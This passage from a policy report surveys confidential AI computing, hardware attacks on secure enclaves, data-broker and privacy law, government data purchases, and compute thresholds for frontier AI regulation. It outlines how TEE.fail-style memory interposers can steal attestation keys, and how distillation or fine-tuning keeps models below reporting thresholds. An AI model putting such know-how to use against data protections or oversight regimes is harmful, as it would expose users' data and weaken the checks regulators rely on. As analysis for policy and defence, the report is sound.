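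The performance loss depends on the workload, because much of it is a fixed overhead each time the processor sends work to the graphics chip. On Nvidia's H200, *EnclaveX* (2026) found that the loss shrank as the model handled longer inputs and more requests at once. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly steady loss, but the larger of its two models could reach its limit with fewer simultaneous requests than without protection.

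### Private AI services from Apple and Google

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for a model on the phone. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises that its servers will use personal data only to answer the request, keep none of it afterwards and never let anyone else, including Apple's staff, see it. The company also wants to let outside researchers check these promises and to make it impossible for an attacker to single out one person's requests.

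The system originally ran only on Apple's own chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announces its extension to Google's data centres, using Nvidia graphics chips, Intel processors with TDX and Google's Titan security chip. Besides using enclaves, Apple keeps a ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the fleet, to make it harder to slip in a doctored machine. The ledger accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. For parts that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation must rest on security hardware from at least two independent makers. Apple also says it will publish all the software for inspection.

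Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025. It supports Pixel features such as Magic Cue, which makes suggestions, and summaries in the Recorder app (Google, *Private AI Compute*). Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes how the system handles a request. The request first passes through a relay, run by another company, that hides the phone's internet address. The phone presents an anonymous token in place of the user's identity. Servers with AMD enclaves receive the request, and the model runs on Google's own AI chips, which Google has hardened to give protection comparable to an enclave's. A server must pass attestation before it gets the secret key that phones look for.

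At launch, however, Google checked that attestation itself. Outsiders could see fingerprints of the software in a public ledger, but Google put off letting experts inspect the attestation evidence until future releases. Users therefore had to rely on Google and the auditors it hired from the security company NCC Group. The auditors found that, under certain conditions, an attacker could use the timing of traffic through the relay to identify users. According to the security news site The Hacker News (2025), Google rated the risk as low because so many people use the system at once.

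### Attacks on the hardware

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on enclaves, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three use a small device placed between a memory module and its slot. Battering RAM and WireTap work only with an older type of memory, but TEE.fail works with the type in current servers. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, relays a report that TEE.fail is cheap and takes three minutes, but also requires the attacker to control the core of the machine's operating system.

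The attacks exploit a shortcut in how these processors encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the same data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext. Someone who watches the memory for long enough can therefore learn which ciphertext stands for which value and use this to work out secrets.

The most valuable secret is the key that signs attestations. An attacker who stole it could convince the hospital that an unprotected machine was a genuine enclave, and the hospital would then send the attacker its decryption key. SecurityWeek reports that the attack also breaks the attestation of Nvidia's graphics chips, because that attestation relies on the enclave in the main processor.

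Intel said *TEE.fail* (2025) did not change its position that its products do not aim to stop physical attacks of this kind. AMD took the same view, and SC Media reported that neither company planned a fix. A full fix would require new hardware. *TEE Anchor* points out that machines in closely guarded data centres are less exposed, since an attacker has to get inside and install the device.

The customer has to trust whoever controls physical access to the machines. An enclave should stop a curious administrator or a criminal who breaks in over the internet, as long as its firmware has no serious flaws. It offers much less protection against a cloud company that opens its own machines, whether by choice or on a government's orders. Some attacks do not need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates a software-only attack that extracts the secret from which an older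 generation of AMD processors derives its attestation keys.

### Choosing between the four

The table uses the most recent measurements above. They come from different models and machines, so only the large differences matter.

| Technique | Whom the user must trust | Cost | What can leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure multi-party computation | The servers not to collude | 10.6 seconds per token (Llama 3.1 8B, 64-token prompt), plus network delay and 160 GB of random material | Whatever the result implies, and everything if the servers collude |
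| Homomorphic encryption | The server to do the right calculation, though not to keep secrets | 94.5 seconds to read 128 tokens, then about 5 minutes per token on an older chip (Llama 3 8B) | Length of the prompt and running time |
| Federated learning | The central server, or enough other participants if they use secure aggregation | No slowdown in the finished model, but large updates to send during training | Training examples, through the updates or the finished model |
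| Secure enclave | The chip maker, the approved software and whoever guards the machine | 1% to 3% if well configured, 30% to 40% with standard settings | Patterns in timing and memory use, and everything after a successful physical attack |

Only the enclave is fast enough today for a service that answers millions of people. The cryptographic methods suit smaller calculations, such as the clinics' total, where a delay of seconds or minutes is acceptable. Organisations can also combine the techniques, for example by adding up federated updates inside an enclave.

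These tools most benefit the customers of an honest organisation whose systems might be breached. If ten hospitals train a model together without pooling their records, a fraud group cannot steal all ten sets from one place, although it can still attack each hospital. The tools do not hinder a stalker who reads public posts.

### The same protection for harmful work

All four techniques can hide data from the party that does the computing, but none of them detects whether the computation is harmful. A state agency could rent an enclave abroad and search millions of faces for protesters without the cloud company being able to see whom the agency was looking for. Two agencies could use multi-party computation to find the names that appear on both of their watch lists without revealing the rest of their lists to each other.

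The fraud group could benefit too, because a provider that can't read its users' prompts can't notice that one of them is writing thousands of scam messages. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that more efficient private inference may complicate monitoring for abuse. Their method is currently too slow to be a likely choice for fraud, since a 200-token message would take at least 35 minutes, and about 17 hours under homomorphic encryption. An enclave doesn't have this delay, and its isolation could also hide what the group on rented chips is training.

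Ma and colleagues suggest that providers could still control access, limit how many requests each user makes and check the model's answers wherever the system reveals them anyway. Google's anonymous tokens already limit use without revealing who the user is. Such limits would slow down a fraud group that depends on a provider's model, but would not affect one that runs an open-weight model in an enclave it rents itself.

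## Laws on collecting, selling and analysing personal data

The techniques described so far protect people only if whoever holds their data chooses to use them. Laws can require a company to collect less data, stop it selling the data it holds, or forbid some uses.

### One location record

Suppose a weather app in Sacramento, California, records that a phone was at a street corner at 8:02 on a Tuesday morning. The record contains no name, only an advertising identifier, a code that lets advertisers recognise the same phone. But if the phone is at one house every night and at one clinic every working day, a few weeks of records will usually identify one person.

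Interface's *Data bought, rights ignored* (2026), a think tank's study of intelligence agencies, describes how location records from phone apps reach buyers. An app may include another company's ready-made code, which sends that company the phone's location. Records may also leave through real-time bidding, the automatic auction that decides which advert to show. All bidders receive details of the phone to help them decide what to offer, including those who lose the auction. A data broker gathers records from many apps and sells them in bulk or through a search tool. Journalists from Netzpolitik.org and Bayerischer Rundfunk showed how easily a buyer could obtain 3.6 billion location points covering millions of people, including soldiers and intelligence staff.

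### Limits on collection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would apply as soon as a weather app collected the location of a phone in Lyon. Its principle of purpose limitation requires a company to collect personal data for a stated purpose and bars it from reusing them in ways incompatible with that purpose. Its principle of data minimisation limits collection to what the purpose requires. A forecast requires only the town the phone is in, not its exact location. Selling the record to a broker is a different purpose, which would normally require the user's valid consent. The GDPR should therefore prevent the record from leaving the app, but the billions of location points on sale suggest that it often doesn't.

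California has a similar rule that collection must be reasonably necessary and proportionate, but the United States has no general federal equivalent.

The GDPR covers only personal data, which means information about someone who can be identified by methods that anyone is reasonably likely to use. As identification gets cheaper, the law should therefore cover more data, including forum posts that an AI agent can trace to their writer for a few dollars. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that would have narrowed the law's coverage by clarifying that data are not personal for a company that cannot itself identify the people in them, even if a later recipient could.

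The EU's national governments rejected that change when they agreed their position on 21 October 2026. According to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they kept the existing definition and added standards for pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes. But they also want to make it easier to train AI on personal data. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) presents this as a weakening of data protection. None of this is law yet, because the governments still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

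The EU's AI Act adds a ban on selling or using AI systems that create or expand face-recognition databases by untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or security cameras. Face search depends on such databases. The ban does not cover a stalker who gathers pictures of one victim, because his search is targeted, and the Act's duties for users exclude purely personal activity anyway. It also does not cover a company that scrapes faces to train an image generator, but the GDPR still applies to that company.

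### Limits on sale

The Sacramento record will probably reach a data broker. California's Delete Act covers these businesses, which sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026), from the state's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, explains that brokers must register every January. They must disclose whether they collected precise locations and whether they shared data with the federal government, the police, AI developers, or actors in China, Iran, North Korea or Russia.

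Since January 2026, California residents have been able to send one free deletion request to every registered data broker through the state's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), instead of contacting each broker separately. *California's Privacy Delete Button* (Jackson, 2026) notes that more than 600 brokers are on the list, and reporters found that 35 had coded their deletion pages to stay out of Google's search results. Brokers had to begin deleting data on 1 August 2026 and must check for requests at least every 45 days.

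If the phone's owner has filed a request, the broker should delete the record and any later ones it receives. There are several ways for the record to survive:

- The owner may have given DROP a name and email address but not the advertising identifier, which is the only thing in the record that the broker can match.
- The broker may have sold the record before its next check, and the buyer does not have to delete its copy.
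- The weather app can keep its own copy, because it deals with the owner directly.

The Delete Act also exempts public records such as voter lists, which Sweeney used to identify patients in hospital records. ABC7 Los Angeles' *California's Delete Act forces brokers to erase personal data starting Aug. 1* (2026) reported that just over 300,000 people, less than 1% of the state's population, were due to have their data deleted. In September, California adopted further legislation to strengthen deletion rights.

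The US Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data bars Americans and American companies from selling it to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or to companies and people tied to those countries. Employment, investment and supplier agreements that would give any of them access to the data are legal only with set security measures. Contracts for sales to other foreign buyers must forbid resale to those countries. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the Department delayed enforcing most of the rule until July 2025 to give companies time to prepare. Another law firm, White & Case (2026), says the rule took full effect on 6 October 2025.

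For location data, "bulk" means more than 1,000 American devices over 12 months. A broker can't avoid the rule by encrypting the data or removing names. But a foreign agency could buy the records of a few dozen exiles without reaching the threshold. The threshold doesn't apply to data about government staff or sensitive government sites, which are covered in any quantity.

Mobile phone companies face separate limits. In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 in favour of the communications regulator's attempt to fine AT&T and Verizon for selling access to customers' locations, as Bode recounts in Techdirt's collection of stories on location data. The ruling concerns the carriers' own data and would not stop a weather app from selling its users' locations.

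### Limits on use

Once a buyer has the data, the law can only limit how it is used. The AI Act bans the police from using live face recognition in public places, with three exceptions. They may use it to search for missing people or particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to counter a specific and imminent threat to life or a real threat of terrorism; and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must allow the use, and a judge or independent authority must approve it beforehand. In an emergency, the police can start without approval, but they must ask for it within 24 hours and delete everything if they don't get it.

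Searching recorded footage is subject to looser conditions than identifying people live, and the November 2025 package proposed postponing the conditions on recorded footage until as late as December 2027. Police could therefore film a protest and identify the marchers afterwards under weaker rules.

The Act also bans AI systems that use only a person's profile or personality to predict whether they will commit a crime. It contains much less about searches of purchased location records, which the GDPR or separate EU rules for the police would have to limit.

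The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, even when a private contractor runs them. The GDPR also excludes national security. A state agency that profiles dissidents would very likely describe its work as national security, and a court would then have to decide whether that description was honest.

| Law | Who must comply | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
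|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Organisations in the EU, and those elsewhere that serve or monitor people there | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Applies since 2018; amendments under negotiation |
| AI Act's bans | Suppliers and professional users of the AI system | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; each country decides whether to fine public bodies | Bans apply since February 2025, fines since August 2025 |
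| Delete Act | Data brokers that do business in California | $200 a day for failing to register, and $200 a day for each ignored deletion request | Deletion required since 1 August 2026 |
| Bulk-data rule | US people and companies | Civil: twice the transaction's value, or a fixed sum of over $300,000 if that is higher. Criminal: $1 million and 20 years in prison | Fully in effect since October 2025 |

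### Fines imposed and fines paid

Under these penalties, a broker that ignored 300,000 Californian deletion requests would owe $60 million a day. The fines so far are much smaller. Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* reports that a Virginia broker agreed to pay $36,400 for registering late, which equals $200 a day for 182 days.

Companies have paid little of the large fines imposed on them in Europe. Ireland's regulator supervises many of the biggest technology companies because they have their European headquarters there. It has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and received barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). A court has to confirm each fine before it is payable, and appeals can take years. The companies may still pay some of the money, since they have offices and customers in Europe.

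Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří* calls the Clearview AI affair a test of GDPR enforcement that is going badly. Clearview, an American company, copies photographs of faces from the web and lets police forces search them. The title puts the number of faces at 60 billion. Italy, Greece and France each fined the company €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The regulators also ordered it to stop collecting their residents' faces and to delete those it had. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not complied. The company has no European office, so regulators have little to seize. In October 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, arguing that regulators had found no way to enforce the fines or the bans.

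The British case is still in the courts. The UK regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine the next year because the company served foreign police forces, but a higher tribunal sided with the regulator in 2025. The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge on 19–21 October 2026. Clearview argues that the UK's version of the GDPR does not apply to it because it is a foreign business that does not monitor anyone's behaviour. It also says an order to delete data could end its business (Burt's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*), perhaps because it can't easily tell which faces are British. The campaign group Privacy International replies that working for foreign police does not exempt the company (Rijo's *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, 2026).

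Clearview has made more concessions in the United States, where it is based. Illinois requires companies to get consent before they collect face data and lets individuals sue. To settle one such case in 2022, Clearview agreed to stop selling database access to most private companies nationwide. A fraud group or stalker should find it harder to become a customer, but the police can still search the database.

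### Governments as buyers

The US government may be the buyer of the Sacramento record. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of a customer's location history. In June 2026, *Chatrie v. United States* extended this reasoning to much shorter periods. But Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026) explains that federal agencies hold that these rulings apply only when the government compels a company to provide data, and that they buy similar records from brokers without a warrant.

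Just Security cites a 2020 report that US Special Operations Command had bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. The FBI's director said in 2023 that the bureau was not then buying location data derived from advertising. In March 2026, his successor told the Senate that the bureau was buying commercial data, a practice that Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It’s Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026) criticises. The Intercept (2025) found contract documents for a shared portal through which spy agencies could use purchased data.

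In 2024, the House of Representatives passed a bill to forbid agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate did not take it up. Similar bills are pending. In September 2026, the intelligence agencies published their first report with statistics on their purchases of sensitive data. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, points out that this widens the transparency gap between them and federal police agencies, which disclose less.

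European agencies buy data too. At least three Hungarian intelligence services have used Webloc, which tracks phones through advertising data, since 2022. Norway's oversight committee found that the country's intelligence service had no clear legal basis for buying metadata (records about communications, not their content) and judged the practice unlawful. Interface surveyed intelligence overseers from 11 democracies. All but one delegation said nobody told them when an agency signed a new data contract, and none could block such a contract.

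### Arguments for and against these purchases

Supporters argue that commercial data help agencies understand foreign threats. The Spokesman-Review notes that government task forces have warned for decades that US intelligence would fall behind if it ignored openly available data about adversaries. Foreign agencies can buy the same records, so an American agency that refused to look at them might not know that its own staff were exposed. A British review quoted by Interface says that intelligence services also train AI models on whole datasets to build general tools, without searching for individuals.

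The main objection to government purchases of personal data is that they reveal just as much about someone as a compelled disclosure would. Advisers to the US Director of National Intelligence warned in a report that commercial data could expose people's private behaviour and social connections if agencies lacked proper controls (CBS News, *U.S. intelligence acquires "significant amount" of Americans' personal data*). According to Just Security, language models make this worse because an analyst can now start with an opinion and ask which people in a dataset hold it. The answers may be wrong, but analysts may still trust them because they are more likely to be blamed for ignoring a real threat than for pursuing an innocent person. There is also a precedent for abuse from the Vietnam War, when the US Army kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, including members of civil rights and anti-war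 groups.

The arguments for an agency buying data are strongest when the targets are foreign or the agency is checking its own exposure, and much weaker when it searches Americans' movements without a warrant. Agencies could keep most of the intelligence value if they needed a judge's approval only for searches about Americans, although separating Americans' records from everyone else's would be difficult. The threat from foreign buyers is also a reason to shrink the market for all buyers, which Interface considers a matter of national security.

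### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The same disagreement led to a legal fight over what an AI company may refuse to do. The Pentagon had been using Anthropic's model Claude on its classified systems under a contract that prohibited mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It then asked Anthropic to allow "any lawful use" of Claude. The Pentagon's chief technology officer argued that no further restriction was needed, because the law and Pentagon policy already barred mass surveillance of Americans.

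That assurance depends on what counts as surveillance. The Pentagon does not count its purchases of commercial data, and the talks apparently failed over these purchases. The Spokesman-Review, citing the New York Times, reports that Anthropic agreed to let the National Security Agency (NSA) use its technology on material collected under foreign-intelligence law, but refused to allow the analysis of unclassified bulk data on Americans. According to the privacy group EPIC, this data included location and web browsing records. The Pentagon dismissed Anthropic's conditions as "ideological whims" and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which shut it out of defence contracts.

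Anthropic sued, but on 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026)). Eastman's *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (2026) defends the ruling, arguing that the military need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. This is a reasonable argument for choosing another supplier, but the label goes further. Anthropic argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, and it has asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicts that the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in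 three major cases since 2018.

Other suppliers have been more willing. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to use their AI on classified networks. OpenAI's terms forbid intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data, but Tech Policy Press notes that the contract excludes the NSA. A company's refusal restricts only its own models, so an agency that has already bought the Sacramento record could analyse it with an open-weight model instead.

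## Compute thresholds and reporting duties

Data-protection laws do little to stop a group from renting chips to train a dangerous model. Monitoring the resources used to build AI suits that case better, and it has become law mainly through compute thresholds. A developer that trains a model with more compute than the threshold has extra duties, such as publishing a safety plan and reporting serious incidents.

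### Why compute became the target

Brundage and colleagues considered monitoring several inputs, and most later proposals focused on hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons. Compute is detectable because a large training run needs a lot of equipment and power. It is excludable because governments can use export controls and licences to keep advanced chips from a buyer, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. It is quantifiable because regulators can measure it with a single number, a count of FLOPs, while no similar unit exists for a researcher's skill or the quality of a dataset.

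A rough calculation shows how much easier it is to notice a large run than a small one. Suppose each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and averages 40% of that in practice. A run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and the rest of the server, the site would draw about 40 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes. A run of 10^24 FLOP would need only 290 chips for the same period, and many ordinary businesses have that much equipment.

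The supply of chips also depends on very few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A few governments can therefore influence who gets the chips. Ansari warns that this concentration is a temporary advantage, since other countries are trying to build their own supply.

### Estimating the compute in a training run

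For a language model, a common estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens it processes in training. The 6 comes from counting operations. To predict a token, the computer multiplies by each weight and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per weight. Working out how to correct the weights takes about four more.

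A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

With 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens, the figure is

6 × (400 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The smaller model falls below every major compute threshold for frontier models. The larger one is far above the European threshold of 10^25 operations but 4% below the American threshold of 10^26, which it would exceed if trained on another 1.7 trillion tokens.

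Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N should include only the parameters used. If the larger model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, its training compute would drop to 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is just under the European threshold too.

The formula covers the main stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers then usually fine-tune the model on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. California's law also counts the compute used in this later training, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The larger model in the example would therefore cross the American threshold after only another 4 × 10^24 FLOP of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

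A developer can do this calculation before training starts, but an outsider needs N and D, which companies often keep secret. Our World in Data notes that about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models.

### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that the model is an exception, but otherwise it must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these laws by a Washington think tank, adds that developers of models above 10^23 FLOP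 have lighter duties, namely technical documentation and a copyright policy. The EU's AI Office can also place a model below 10^25 FLOP in the systemic-risk category.

In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for training a model. Developers planning a larger training run had to report it to the federal government, describe how they protected the model's weights and share the results of safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, because a much smaller model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen. The order also contained rules for cloud companies with foreign customers. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but state laws still use the 10^26 threshold.

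California's SB 53 sets two levels of duty, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. Any developer above the compute threshold must publish a high-level transparency report. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a full framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each model they release. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. These large developers must describe whether and how they deal with such risks, but the law sets no standard for how well they must do so. Developers must normally report safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

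New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than California's law. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes how the amendments brought it into line with California's. The act now uses the same compute and revenue tests but sets a shorter deadline, 72 hours, for most incident reports. New York's financial regulator will write the detailed rules and enforce them.

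| Rule | Compute threshold | Main duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Applies since August 2025 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for biological-sequence models | Report training plans, security measures and test results to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
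| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP, with further duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and model reports, report incidents | Applies since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP, with further duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also requires developers to bring in outside evaluators. California and New York considered that requirement and dropped it. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, complains in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing American law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. A company that published a weak plan and followed it could comply with SB 53.

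### Federal action since the order

The Trump administration has opposed state AI laws, and in December 2025 it created a task force to challenge them in court. But it became more worried about the most capable models in April 2026, when Anthropic gave a restricted group access to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. According to CSIS, officials considered a compulsory review before release. The order they issued in June instead set up a voluntary scheme for early government access. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation also has agreements with five developers to test models before release.

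The administration intervened more directly with particular models. On 12 June, it used export controls to block non-US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. ARI reports that the administration also asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, and calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. The government seems to have chosen these models for their capabilities rather than the amount of compute used to train them.

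Congress has considered several replacements for the state laws. A bipartisan House draft from June would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft from September would also override state laws, but it would go much further than SB 53 by giving AI companies a duty of care and letting the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

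### Who checks the figures

Ansari points out that the European and American thresholds both rely on figures that developers report themselves. No regulator can independently confirm by technical means that a figure is right or that a company has disclosed all its large runs. A regulator could still compare a company's figure with its electricity and cloud bills, and an employee might expose a false one.

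Outside estimates are a poor substitute for reporting. In May 2026, according to CSIS, Epoch AI's estimates put only three models above 10^26 FLOP: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. By December, Our World in Data cited an estimate of about 9.4 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These figures are educated guesses, and Anthropic has said that outsiders usually overestimate how much compute its models take.

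Self-reported figures are useful for regulating a company with offices, investors and a reputation to protect, but the group using rented chips would not report. Even if it did, its work might fall far below any threshold, because it could start from an open-weight model. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a two-millionth of the American threshold. Eight of the chips in the earlier example could finish the job in under four hours.

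Compute thresholds therefore guard against misuse mainly by putting duties on the companies whose models a misuser might borrow, steal or rent. This helps only if the models that would be dangerous in a misuser's hands are above the threshold.

### How well compute predicts danger

Evidence from Anthropic suggests that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP misses many dangerous models. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, were trained with less compute than that, even counting reinforcement learning and other late training.

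The threshold tracks capability imperfectly. Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, both released in early 2025, are above 10^26 on Epoch AI's estimates, while some newer and much more capable Claude models are below it. If Anthropic has trained at least one model above the threshold, California would still treat the company as a frontier developer, but the law's reporting duties for individual models would not cover its models below the threshold.

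Kaplan wrote "most", however, and the exceptions matter. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Vladimir Nesov replied that Mythos and Fable, the largest Claude models, could still have taken more than 10^26 FLOP. If so, the threshold would still cover the models that worried the White House. Nesov also guessed that a model like the first Fable took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that training methods had since become about three times as efficient. If both guesses are right, a developer could now make an equally capable model with about 10^26 FLOP, and with somewhat less after the next improvement.

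### Getting more from the same compute

Efficiency gains of this kind have been large, but estimates vary with the method. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and public datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two effects multiply, the total gain is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

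The gain for the largest models is probably higher. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements do little in small runs but help more as training compute increases. An experiment at 10^19 FLOP would miss much of their benefit. This is mildly reassuring about misuse, because a group with a few hundred chips would gain less from the newest methods than a company with 100,000.

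Prices give another estimate. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) notes that the computing for GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. That is a 3.2-fold fall per year, but some of it came from cheaper hardware, which does not change the number of FLOPs.

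If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^26 / g^t FLOP after t years. The requirement would fall to 10^25 FLOP in about three and a half years if g is 1.9, or two years if g is 3.2. A law with a fixed threshold would by then miss models as capable as those it was written to cover.

Distillation shortens the wait by training a smaller model on the answers of a larger one. The smaller model picks up much of the larger one's skill without repeating all its training. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example writes 2 trillion tokens of training text for an 8-billion-parameter model. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so writing the text takes 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Training the small model on it takes another 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP. The total is about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP,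 which is less than a fiftieth of the compute used to train the large model and well below every frontier threshold.

An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have covered distilled models if their training had cost at least $5 million in compute. CSIS suspects that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which reportedly cost about $6 million, prompted this provision. Legislators later removed it, probably because another technique could produce small, powerful models without distillation, and the provision would not have covered them. Anthropic instead proposes that developers watch for outsiders who collect a model's answers in bulk to copy the model.

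None of the thresholds counts compute used after training. A model that works through a problem at length, or makes many attempts and keeps the best, can often match a larger model that answers at once. A model with 70 billion parameters uses about 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP to write a million tokens of reasoning on one problem. This is a tiny fraction of the compute used in training and does not change the model's legal status, but it may determine whether the model breaks into a particular network. Users can also add tools and instructions that the developer never tested.

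### Thresholds as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of this. They need the FLOP count only to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, not to measure danger. A developer knows roughly how much compute a run will take before it begins, but nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. A threshold also spares the many small developers whose models are very unlikely to be near the frontier. If a harmless model is above the line, its developer only has to do some extra testing and paperwork, so low precision is tolerable.

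In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed that federal law should cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least annually and might later add a threshold based on capabilities. Covered developers would have to test whether their models could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, among other dangers, and have an independent evaluator check the results.

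Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the lower threshold in December, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports. He said a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss strong models and had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, outside the rules. He also expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. His argument deserves some credit because it favours heavier regulation of his own company, although a large company can afford compliance more easily than a rival that has just passed the revenue test.

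Other experts want to raise the European threshold instead. Ansari cites a recommendation to move it from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, with regular reviews, because developers keep using more compute. Our World in Data estimates that the compute used for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, a rate at which the typical figure rises tenfold in about 19 months. A fixed threshold would soon cover many models that are well behind the frontier. But growing efficiency is a reason to lower the threshold, and a regulator that looks only at FLOPs can't tell which trend matters more for a given danger.

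A threshold could measure something other than compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Loss reflects better data and methods as well as more compute, so a limit based on it would account for efficiency gains. But Kaplan objects that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Those skills are among the most relevant to misuse.

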